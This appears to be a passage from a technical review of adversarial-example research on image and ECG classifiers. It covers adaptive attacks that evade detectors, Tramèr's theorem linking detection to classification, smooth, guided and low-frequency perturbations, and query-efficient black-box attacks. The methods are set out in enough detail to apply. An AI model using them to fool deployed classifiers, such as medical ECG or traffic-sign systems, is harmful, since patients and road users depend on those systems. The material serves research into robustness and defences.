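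Attackers hardly needed the detector's weights either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the detector with the extra class on separate halves of the MNIST data, then attacked one copy and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at a distance of 5.3, compared with a distance of 5.1 in the same experiment without the detector.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a study of thirteen later defences, published between 2018 and 2020, and reports that adaptive attacks broke all of them. Some recent detector papers, such as *GraphRectify* (2026), therefore include attacks that target the classifier and detector jointly. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that such an attack may fail because the gradient is obstructed rather than because the detector is robust.

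### Matching the hidden layers of natural images

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed one attack for many detectors. Many detectors assume that adversarial and natural images produce different values in a network's hidden layers. The statistical indistinguishability attack removes this difference. It perturbs 250 images at once and minimises

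γ Σᵢ MMDᵢ(X_g, X + Δ) + Σⱼ L(θ, xⱼ + δⱼ, tⱼ).

The second sum is the usual loss for pushing each image xⱼ into a chosen wrong class tⱼ. In the first sum, X_g is a set of natural images that the model already puts in those classes, and i runs over the network's layers. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. It is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution.

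Kaya and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of 0.03. SAMMD, the strongest detector that tests sets of images, needed only 30 images to detect ordinary PGD every time. When the attack matched only the last hidden layer, SAMMD detected 1% of 100-image sets, but tests on most earlier layers still detected 80 to 100%. Matching all layers reduced detection to 0 to 3% at every layer, and 97% of the images still received the wrong label the attacker chose. That detection rate is no better than chance, since the tests allow false alarms on about 5% of natural sets.

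The weight γ controls the trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. At γ = 32, SAMMD detected 6% of sets of 300. At γ = 128, it detected 0.3%, but the attack success rate fell to 58%.

The attack also worked against four detectors that judge one image at a time, although these were already weak. Kaya and colleagues set each detector to catch 95% of attacks and measured the share of clean images it wrongly flagged. The density detector from the 2017 study flagged 40% of clean images when set to catch PGD and 95% when set to catch the new attack, which is no better than guessing. For the other three detectors, the share rose from 34–83% to 88–92%.

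A defender with enough attacked images could still detect the attack. SAMMD caught it 78% of the time when given 2,000 adversarial examples, half of them for tuning. Evasion also transferred poorly to networks the attacker had no access to. On those networks, 24 to 46% of the images received the chosen label, and a test on the most revealing layer caught 84 to 99% of sets of 100 images. The attack's objective has no term for the pixels, so an attacker who expects a detector of Fourier spectra would have to add one.

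In text, a language model's probability score can flag improbable strings, and fluent attacks are harder to flag.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an adversarial image is not much easier than classifying it correctly, if computing time does not matter. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes up to a given distance can be turned into a classifier robust to changes up to half that distance.

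A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every input within ε of x, either rejects the input or labels it correctly. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂ that someone may have attacked, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
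2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the label of x′. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x is an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly too. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

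Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled point within ε/2 is robust at ε.

The proof of the first result needs only the triangle inequality, so the result holds for any distance measure that satisfies it. It therefore applies to an attacker limited in both the largest pixel change and the total variation of the perturbation. A detector that is robust under both limits yields a classifier that is robust when both are halved. The result does not apply to stickers measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because this measure violates the triangle inequality.

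Tramèr used the theorem to check the robustness claimed for 14 published detectors. For most of them, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting three error rates from 100%: clean images flagged, attacks missed and clean images misclassified. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30% at that distance. The claim for another detector was at least 74% on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. In most of the papers, the detector had been tested only against attacks that ignored it.

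The same check works with newer classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 review reaches 75% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A detector reported to exceed 75% at 16/255 would imply a classifier that exceeds 75% at 8/255, which is better than any in the review.

Such a claim is suspicious, but the theorem does not refute it, because nobody can complete the search in step 2. Up to 9³⁰⁷² images lie within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image. Perhaps classifiers could be much more robust with unlimited computing time for each image.

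Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% accuracy on perturbed training images and falls short only on new ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that the main problem is a lack of data. For some artificial datasets, more computation does help.

A defender can still try step 2 with gradient descent. If the detector is as robust as claimed, any accepted input the search finds will have the correct label. If the label is wrong, the search has found an adversarial example that evades the detector, and the robustness claim is false for that image.

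Certified defences, which have provable accuracy guarantees, closely match the factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and an efficient certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem's definition of robustness also counts failures that no attacker would find. A detector that relies on a secret could therefore be useful in practice without implying that a robust classifier exists.

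### A total-variation defence for stop signs

Raju and Lipasti, in *BlurNet* (2020), report that a defence based on smoothness mostly withstood an adaptive attack. They trained a traffic-sign classifier with a penalty on the total variation of its first-layer feature maps. Black and white stickers on a stop sign cause sharp spikes in these maps, and the penalty teaches the network to smooth them out. When the attack targeted the wrong label that was easiest to reach, it succeeded on 90% of images against the ordinary network and 17.5% against the defended one. Adapting the attack to the defence raised the latter figure to 20%. The defence reduced accuracy on clean signs from 91% to 85.6%.

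The test used only 40 photographs, so one image accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The adaptive attack was also weak. It added the total variation of the feature maps to the quantity the attacker minimises. This restricts the attacker for no clear benefit, because the defence does not reject images with high total variation. With a tenth of the training penalty, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the plain one (25% compared with 30%). In the main setting, its perturbations were only about a fifth as large as those of the plain attack. A stronger attack might well succeed more than 20% of the time.

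The defence also works only against stickers. When Raju and Lipasti let the attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255, ten steps of PGD fooled the defended network every time. They conclude that defences should target a particular class of attack.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against sticker-like patches and found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed some, while others with complex or random components held up better. The paper suggests this is because these components make gradient optimisation difficult. If so, a better attack might still get past them, as happened with the dropout detector.

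### A claim of provable detection

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, claim the first theoretical guarantees for detecting adversarial examples. Their detector scales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to the prime number just below or just above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. It then finds the image's nearest clean neighbours by the network's features and, separately, by the rounded pixels. An attack should shift the features towards another class while changing the rounded pixels much less, so the two sets of neighbours should no longer match. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks.

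The main theorem gives a minimum gap between the mismatch for clean images and the mismatch for attacked ones. If the theorem's bounds for the two cases overlap, this minimum is zero and the theorem guarantees no gap. The bound for an attacked image depends on how far apart its neighbours lie in feature space, which an attacker could try to control. The proof also assumes that the features move in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Under this assumption, harmless noise of the same size should create a gap too, so the theorem does not distinguish attacks from such noise.

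Kaul and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits, and the detector still caught 84 to 90% of their attacks. However, keeping the bits secret may hide very little from an attacker. In the paper's examples with 10,000 levels, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a secret bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, which is less than one step on the 255-step scale. An attacker at this resolution could predict the rounded image almost exactly.

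Tramèr's check also gives reason for caution about the results against ordinary attacks. If half of the test images were attacked, 97.9% accuracy against AutoAttack means the missed-attack and false-alarm rates add up to 4.2%. Combined with a classifier that is wrong on 5% of clean images, this detector would imply a robust accuracy of about 91% at half the attack budget. The best classifiers in Tramèr's 2022 comparison reached 79 to 85%, depending on which of the paper's two budgets applies.

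The detector was least accurate on images altered by Gaussian blur, at 85.7%. Kaul and colleagues list smooth, low-frequency changes as a limitation because blur distorts the features and the rounded pixels in similar ways. They used a fixed amount of blur, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging smooth change would be a harder test.

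## How is an attack made as smooth as the image it changes, and what does that cost?

An attack that smooths its perturbation equally everywhere can't make sharp changes at edges and in textures, where people are least likely to notice them. The attacker can instead match the perturbation's smoothness to the image's, so that it stays flat in flat regions but can change sharply where the image does.

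Smoothing of either kind usually forces the attacker to make a larger change. In the experiments below, it made the L2 size of the perturbation between a sixth larger and about eight times as large, depending on the attack and the images. The apparent decrease in perturbation size in one well-known result is due more to the attack used for comparison than to smoothing.

### The same smoothing everywhere

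The simplest smooth attack adds the perturbation's total variation to the loss the attacker minimises. Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016 to make perturbations that survive printing. Total variation depends on the height of a jump but not on its position, so a jump from 1 to −1 adds 2 to the penalty whether it follows the outline of a dog or crosses a clear sky.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *SmoothFool*, measure roughness as the part of the perturbation that a blur would remove,

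Ω(δ) = ‖δ − h∗δ‖²,

where h∗δ is a blurred copy of δ. Their attack finds a perturbation with little roughness as follows:

1. Run DeepFool to find a point x_p close to the image x and just across the decision boundary.
2. Compute n, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at x_p.
3. Blur n with a Gaussian filter of width σ pixels, which gives a smooth direction ñ.
4. Treat the boundary as flat and move from x along ñ until reaching it.
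5. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The direct route to a flat boundary runs along n. Moving along ñ instead multiplies the distance by

|n||ñ| / (n·ñ) = 1/cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two directions. If the blur leaves the direction almost unchanged, smoothness costs next to nothing. If it removes most of n, the angle approaches 90° and the distance grows without limit. The factor |g|/|Pg| derived earlier is the special case in which a projection replaces the blur.

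Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Ordinary clipping limits each pixel's value separately, which puts sharp edges back into a smooth perturbation. SmoothFool instead blurs the excess with the same filter and subtracts the result from the pixel and its neighbours, repeating this until every pixel is valid.

With σ = 2, SmoothFool fooled two ImageNet networks on more than 99.9% of images. A blur one pixel wide would remove 4 to 5% of the energy of its perturbations and 83 to 87% of the energy of DeepFool's. Dabouei and colleagues write that their perturbations are only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's, but their table gives ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 on handwritten digits, 2.0 to 2.3 on ImageNet and about 8 on CIFAR-10.

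They also tried Ω as an ordinary penalty, minimised by gradient descent. This fooled the ImageNet networks on only 58 and 63% of images, and its perturbations were rougher than SmoothFool's and more than eight times larger. They had chosen the penalty's weight to maximise smoothness, so a smaller weight might have fooled the networks more often.

Attacks can still succeed when the perturbation is blurred very widely. On CIFAR-10, a blur about as wide as the image reduces the perturbation to nearly the same colour shift at every pixel, yet this fooled the networks on at least half of the images. Some classes were much more sensitive than others. At σ = 100, one network failed on 52% of birds but only 6.5% of cars.

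SmoothFool also did well against defences it had not been designed for. A CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples misclassified 12% of DeepFool's images and 73% of SmoothFool's at σ = 5. But neither attack had a fixed limit on perturbation size, and SmoothFool's perturbations were larger, so the gap may reflect size as much as smoothness. Training on SmoothFool examples with σ = 1 cut that attack's success rate to 11.5%, but SmoothFool with σ = 5 still succeeded 53% of the time.

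### Smoothing guided by the image

A Gaussian blur smooths the same way at an edge as anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues, who also designed the magnifier described earlier, replace it with a filter built from the image under attack.

The attack treats the image as a graph whose nodes are pixels, and connects neighbouring pixels i and j with a weight wᵢⱼ. The weight is the product of two factors, one that decreases as their difference in colour grows and another that decreases as the distance between them grows. Two neighbouring pixels of blue sky have a large weight, while a sky pixel and an adjacent roof pixel have a weight near zero.

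Let z be any perturbation, however rough. The smoothed perturbation δ is the one that minimises

(α/2) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (δᵢ/√Dᵢ − δⱼ/√Dⱼ)² + (1 − α) Σᵢ (δᵢ − zᵢ)²,

where Dᵢ is the sum of the weights at pixel i. The first term makes δ similar at pixels that are similar in the image. The second keeps δ close to z. The smoothing parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At α = 0 the filter does nothing.

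The expression is quadratic, so its minimum has an exact formula. Write N for the matrix with entries wᵢⱼ/√(DᵢDⱼ) and I for the identity matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α(I − N)δ + (1 − α)(δ − z) = 0,

and therefore

δ = (1 − α)(I − αN)⁻¹ z.

The smoothed perturbation is z multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the image. Zhang and colleagues then rescale each row of the matrix to sum to 1, so that smoothing leaves a constant perturbation unchanged.

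### Four pixels

Take a row of four pixels, dark, dark, light, light. Let the weight be 1 within each pair and 0 across the edge, and let α = 0.9. Every Dᵢ is then 1, and the formula for the first pair becomes

δ₁ − 0.9δ₂ = 0.1z₁ and δ₂ − 0.9δ₁ = 0.1z₂.

Adding the equations gives δ₁ + δ₂ = z₁ + z₂, so the filter preserves the pair's average. Subtracting them gives 1.9(δ₁ − δ₂) = 0.1(z₁ − z₂), so the difference within the pair shrinks to about 0.05 (0.1/1.9) of its original size. The second pair behaves the same way.

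The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has no difference within either pair, so it passes unchanged despite the jump in the middle. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) consists entirely of differences within pairs, so it shrinks to about (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05).

Suppose a uniform filter instead replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end pixels at the borders. It turns (1, 1, −1, −1) into (1, ⅓, −⅓, −1). This reduces the jump at the edge from 2 to ⅔, although the edge in the image would have helped to hide the larger jump.

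In textured areas, the guided filter ties each pixel mainly to the neighbours that most resemble it, so the perturbation can change about as often as the texture does. In flat areas, how far the filter smooths depends on α. At least where all pixels have the same total weight, the formula is equivalent to averaging z over random walks on the graph with a mean length of α/(1 − α) steps. That is 9 steps for α = 0.9 and about 330 for α = 0.997, the value Zhang and colleagues used for ImageNet. In a flat region, a walk of 330 steps ends roughly 18 pixels from its start.

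### Attacking through the filter

The crudest way to use the filter is to smooth the gradient before each PGD step, which Zhang and colleagues tried and call "quick and dirty". The attack rescales every step to a fixed length, even when smoothing has removed most of the gradient. A step along what remains may raise the loss only slightly, so the attack needs a larger perturbation. The problem is worst on handwritten digits, which consist of flat black and white areas.

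Their main method is a change of variables. The attacker optimises the unsmoothed z and applies the filter S inside the objective, which is otherwise close to that of the Carlini–Wagner attack:

minimise λ‖Sz‖² + ℓ(x + Sz),

where ℓ is positive until the model makes an error. The search starts from z = 0. As with the blur described earlier, the filter acts twice in each round, once on z to produce the perturbation and once on the gradient that updates z.

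Inverting the matrix is practical for handwritten digits but requires too much computation for photographs. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues instead solve the linear equations approximately with 50 steps of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only repeated multiplication by a sparse matrix. In the 2020 version of their paper, they report an average of 205 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 47 for the plain Carlini–Wagner attack.

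For α below 1 the filter has an inverse, so the attacker could still produce any perturbation with a large enough z. Producing (1, −1, 1, −1) would take a z 19 times as large, and at α = 0.997 the roughest patterns would take a z up to about 670 times as large. The results are smooth because the search starts at zero and stops long before z gets that large.

### What smoothing cost on digits and ImageNet

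In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared both smooth attacks with their plain versions. Each cell gives the mean L2 distortion, which is the average size of the perturbation over successful attacks, followed by the success rate.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Inception-v3 | ResNetV2 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.49 (100%) | 4.91 (99%) | 9.84 (99%) | 6.43 (95%) |
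| Smooth Carlini–Wagner | 1.97 (100%) | 3.00 (99%) | 5.99 (98%) | 6.22 (75%) |
| PGD | 1.71 (100%) | 1.80 (100%) | 3.63 (100%) | 3.89 (100%) |
| Smooth PGD | 3.36 (97%) | 2.10 (96%) | 4.80 (93%) | 7.86 (69%) |

On Inception-v3, smoothing seems to have reduced the distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 4.91 to 3.00 with no loss of success. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising, and in the 2020 version they suggest that smoothness requires no extra distortion because the image guides the filter. Guidance can reduce the distortion that smoothness adds, but the smallest smooth perturbation that fools the network can never be smaller than the smallest unrestricted one, because a prior only narrows the attacker's choice.

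The plain Carlini–Wagner attack had therefore not found the smallest distortion that would fool the network. Plain PGD confirms this, since it fooled the same network on every image with a mean distortion of only 1.80. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD at several target distortions and kept the smallest successful one for each image. They suspect that Adam, the Carlini–Wagner attack's optimiser, handles the L2 penalty badly. Filtering the gradient may have helped the smooth attack find better solutions in the time available, but the experiment does not isolate the reason.

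The PGD rows give a better idea of how much smoothing weakens the attack, although they use the cruder method. On Inception-v3, smoothing raised the mean distortion from 1.80 to 2.10, or 17%, and the smooth attack failed on 4% of images. On ResNetV2 the distortion rose by 32%, and on digits it nearly doubled. The true increases are probably somewhat larger, because the smooth attack's average excludes the images on which it failed.

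This omission matters most for the adversarially trained network, where smoothing cut the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate from 95% to 75%, although the two versions of the attack had similar distortions (6.43 and 6.22). On an adversarially trained digit network, smoothing raised the success rate from 93% to 99%. Both networks were trained on single-step attacks, a weak form of adversarial training, and plain PGD still fooled them on every image.

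Smoothing made the Carlini–Wagner perturbations harder to see. Zhang and colleagues scored the images by most apparent distortion, the measure that agreed best with human ratings in an earlier comparison of fifteen. The smooth version scored better on 93% of ImageNet images. Its perturbations were also smaller, which must explain some of the gain, so a comparison with plain PGD would be more informative. The smooth perturbations stayed invisible under the magnifier too, though Zhang and colleagues caution that an algorithm might still detect them.

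In the bilateral-filter test described earlier, the smooth Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 68% of images and the plain version on 82%. When only perturbations with a distortion of up to 5 are counted, the smooth attack succeeded on 67% of images and the plain one on 50%. The plain attack had the higher overall rate because many of its successes used larger changes, which were often clearly visible.

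### Smoothness under different norms

The choice of norm also affects how rough a perturbation is, even without a smoothness prior. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean length. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation under an Lp budget has

|δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)).

Suppose one pixel has twice the gradient of its neighbour. At p = 2 it changes twice as much as the neighbour, at p = 1.4 about 5.7 times as much, and at p = 1.1 about a thousand times as much. As p approaches 1, the attack concentrates on a few isolated pixels. As p approaches infinity, all pixels change by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient matter.

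Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect for p between 1 and 2. They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets and set each budget to reduce accuracy to a third of its normal value. They then scored the perturbations with three measures of smoothness:

- how much the perturbation changes under Gaussian blurs of increasing width
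- how much it changes when a filter removes more and more of its high frequencies
- how badly the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels predict each pixel.

Smoothness rose with p but levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity, the concentration of the perturbation in few pixels, peaked near p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 balanced the two best. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, varied more and were mostly higher. The search algorithm also affected the scores, which changed noticeably between p = 1 and p = 1.01, where a different algorithm was needed.

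All three measures also depend on the size of the perturbation. Doubling every pixel change doubles the roughness, so a fainter perturbation with the same pattern counts as smoother. Some of the improvement with p could therefore come from perturbations with smaller Euclidean length. Dabouei and colleagues avoid this by dividing roughness by the total energy of the perturbation. The range of p also excludes L∞, the usual norm for PGD.

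### Penalising pixels at the limit

Under an L∞ budget, much of the visible speckle comes from pixels that the attack has changed by the maximum allowed. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets these pixels by keeping the budget ε and adding a soft penalty, λ‖δ‖∞, on the largest change to any pixel. The penalty has a similar purpose to a smoothness prior, but it is not one, because it does not compare neighbouring pixels.

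The largest change depends on only a few pixels at a time, which makes the penalty awkward for gradient descent. Dai and colleagues rewrite it as

λ‖δ‖∞ = max δ·v, over all v with Σ|vᵢ| ≤ λ.

The second variable, v, tracks which pixels have the largest changes. In each round, the attack takes its usual step, subtracts a multiple of v and projects the result back into the budget. It then adds a multiple of the new perturbation to v. If v exceeds its own limit, a projection moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, so the smallest reach zero first. Subtracting the multiple of v therefore mainly affects pixels whose changes have stayed near the budget's limit for several rounds.

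The method can be added to existing transfer attacks because it doesn't change how they choose a direction. Dai and colleagues tested it on seven attacks with a budget of 16/255, building the examples on a ResNet-50. They measured visibility mainly with image-quality scores such as LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a neural network. LPIPS fell by 17% on average, while the success rate rose slightly for six attacks and fell by 0.4 percentage points for the seventh. The success rates are averaged over the ResNet-50 itself and seven other models, so they do not measure transfer alone.

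MI-FGSM, an iterated sign attack that averages its gradients over time, improved the most. Its LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198, while its success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest pixel change usually stayed at the limit of 16/255, but the typical change shrank by about a quarter, judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratios. Dai and colleagues think fewer pixels reached that limit.

A smaller budget would also make the perturbation less visible. Both versions of MI-FGSM were therefore tested with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 to rule this out as the explanation. At equal success rates, the version with the penalty had better scores throughout.

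The same comparison changes how attacks rank. At 16/255, plain PGD looks cleaner than stronger transfer attacks, but it succeeds only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reach that rate with smaller budgets, where they score better than PGD. With a vision transformer as the substitute model and success rates of about 63%, the strongest attack with the penalty had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.162 for TESSER, a transfer attack that smooths its perturbations with a Gaussian filter. Much of this lead may come from the strength of the underlying attack.

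No penalty was clearly best in Dai and colleagues' results. Their table gives the L2 penalty a slightly higher success rate than the L∞ penalty, 44.6% compared with 44.2%, although their text says L∞ had the highest rate of the three options. The L1 penalty was best on NIQE, a score of how natural an image looks on its own. No people rated the images, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

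### Smoothed electrocardiograms

Clinicians have judged smoothed attacks on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as a curve. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that PGD adds small square waves that a heart would not produce. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

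Their attack also searches over an unsmoothed variable, but its filter does not depend on the shape of the curve. The attack computes five Gaussian-weighted averages of the variable, over windows of 5 to 19 time steps, and adds their mean to the recording. The weights in each window sum to 1, so limiting the unsmoothed variable to ±ε also keeps the perturbation within ±ε. The attacker runs ordinary PGD for 20 steps to get a starting point, then 40 steps through the filter.

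The target, a 13-layer convolutional network with 88% accuracy, sorts recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis on 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Han and colleagues compared how visible the smoothed attack and PGD were, but not how often each succeeded, so we can't tell from the 74% how much smoothing weakened the attack.

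In the first of two tests, two clinicians, one of them a heart rhythm specialist, looked at 250 pairs of recordings, each an original and its smoothed adversarial version, and decided whether both belonged to the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so the changes almost always preserved the label.

The two clinicians then tried to tell altered recordings from originals in 100 pairs for each attack, and identified 95% of the PGD examples but only 62% of the smoothed ones. Han and colleagues overstate this result when they call the smoothed examples "indistinguishable to cardiologists". If the task was to pick the altered recording in each pair, guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 pairs. The rhythm specialist was right 65% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing, while the other clinician's 59% could be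 luck.

The attack caused a wrong diagnosis in 74% of cases, counted across all four classes. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, it aimed for the label "normal". A news report by Medical Xpress (2020) wrongly describes the 74% as the rate at which the network mistook normal recordings for atrial fibrillation. The report also includes the researchers' caveat that an attacker would need direct access to the data from the device.

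The smoothed perturbations did not need exact values to fool the network. Han and colleagues added random noise to one adversarial recording, smoothed the perturbation again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 new versions. The same procedure could produce new adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully.

*ECGadv* (2019), a separate study of attacks on electrocardiogram classifiers, helps explain why clinicians keep the original label. Three cardiologists looked at a shuffled set of 48 original and altered recordings and gave every altered one the same label as its original. They based their labels on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. They noticed some of the small changes but thought the instrument might have caused them.

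## Are low-frequency perturbations stronger or weaker than unrestricted ones?

Low-frequency perturbations are weaker when the attacker has full access to an undefended model, because the restriction rules out some of the most damaging changes. They are often stronger when the attacker can only query the model or must transfer the attack to a defended one. The restriction cannot improve on the best perturbation within a given budget, but attackers with limited access rarely find that one, and searching only low frequencies can bring them closer to it.

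### Keeping only the slowest waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of cosine waves. For a d × d channel X, the size of each wave is

V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁)N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d],

where the sum runs over all pixels (i₁, i₂), numbered from 0. Larger values of j₁ and j₂ mean faster waves, and V(0, 0) is proportional to the average brightness. The constants are N(0) = √(1/d) and N(j) = √(2/d) for all other j. They make the transform preserve Euclidean length, so an L2 budget means the same for coefficients as for pixels.

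Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restrict an attack to low frequencies by a change of variables:

1. Choose a fraction r and optimise only the rd × rd slowest coefficients in each colour channel.
2. Set all other coefficients to zero and invert the transform to get the perturbation δ.
3. To update the coefficients, compute the gradient of the loss for the image, apply the DCT to it and drop the high-frequency entries.

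For a 224 × 224 colour image and r = 1/8, this leaves 28 × 28 coefficients in each of three channels. The attacker searches 2,352 dimensions, 1/64 of the original 150,528. The highest-frequency remaining wave takes about eight pixels to go from light to dark.

### The cost with full access to the model

Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet images with several values of r. The distances below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report, relative to the unrestricted attack.

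| Share of coefficients kept | Dimensions | Relative L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 1 | 100% |
| 1/64 | 2,352 | 1.6 | 100% |
| 1/256 | 588 | 2.4 | 95.5% |
| 1/1,024 | 147 | 2.4 | 56% |

The distance in the last row probably stops growing because the average leaves out the images on which the attack failed.

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the square-root law for random directions predicts a distance 8 times as large, but the measured factor was only 1.6. By the first-order formula |g|/|Pg|, this implies that about 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the waves. This estimate is rough because the Carlini–Wagner attack does not always find the smallest perturbation.

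Restricting perturbations to low frequencies also weakened attacks with a fixed L∞ budget. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked NasNet, an ImageNet classifier without adversarial training. The low-frequency attack succeeded less often than the unrestricted one, but more often than attacks restricted to other frequencies.

How much a restriction to low frequencies weakens an attack probably depends on the architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed attacked and clean images through a filter that keeps only low frequencies, then gradually widened the filter. Convolutional networks at first classified both kinds of image about equally well. As the filter widened, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell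 to zero. Vision transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies.

These curves show which frequencies an ordinary attack relies on, but they don't show which ones an attacker could use. Guo and colleagues used only low-frequency perturbations and fooled their classifier on every image, so filtering out high frequencies would not protect a convolutional network from an attacker who expects the filter.

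Models that process both images and text are vulnerable at different frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adds equally strong noise in different bands and finds that accuracy falls most when the noise is in the band to which the model is most sensitive. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples at a budget of 8/255. But the paper rejects a purely low-frequency explanation because low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise made the models about equally unstable.

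### Why a low-frequency search needs fewer queries

A black-box attacker without a substitute model has to find useful directions by trial and error. Restricting the search to low frequencies reduces the number of trials only if those frequencies contain more than their share of useful directions. The usual explanation, which *AdvSplat* (2026) gives for its attack on models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs, is incomplete because it mentions only that fewer dimensions mean fewer directions to explore.

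To see why, suppose the attacker tries a random step of length 1. In all d dimensions, the step typically changes the loss by about |g|/√d. If the attacker samples only from k allowed dimensions, the change is about |Pg|/√k. The restriction therefore multiplies the typical change by

√(d/k) · |Pg|/|g|.

For a random subspace, |Pg|/|g| is about √(k/d), so its product with √(d/k) is about 1 and the attacker gains nothing. For the 2,352 slowest waves, √(d/k) is 8 and the share estimated above makes |Pg|/|g| about 0.63, so each random step changes the loss about five times as much as an unrestricted step of the same size. Guo and colleagues found a consistent pattern: random noise of a given size fooled a ResNet-50 most often when they drew it from about 1/64 of the frequencies, and least often when they drew it from all of them.

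The boundary attack uses such random steps and needs only the model's final label:

1. Start from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants.
2. Add a small random change that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
3. Move a little towards the original.
4. Query the model and keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.

Guo and colleagues drew the random change in step 2 from low DCT frequencies. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, drew it from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer graphics uses for textures such as clouds. Both papers report gains:

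| Test | Ordinary noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: boundary attack, median queries | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| Guo and colleagues: NES attack, median queries | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Brunner and colleagues: boundary attack, success within 15,000 queries | 33% | 57% |
| Brunner and colleagues: boundary attack on robust models, median L2 distance after 1,000 queries | 20.2 | 15.1 |
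| Brunner and colleagues: random guessing on robust models, median L2 distance | 11.15 | 4.28 |

In the first row, the attacker accepts any wrong label and succeeds once the typical change is below about 8/255 per colour value. Guo and colleagues describe a nearly fourfold reduction in queries, but not all of it comes from restricting the noise to low frequencies. Their low-frequency version also takes larger fixed sideways steps and queries the model once per round instead of twice. If querying once per round halves the number of queries, low frequencies account for a factor of about 1.8.

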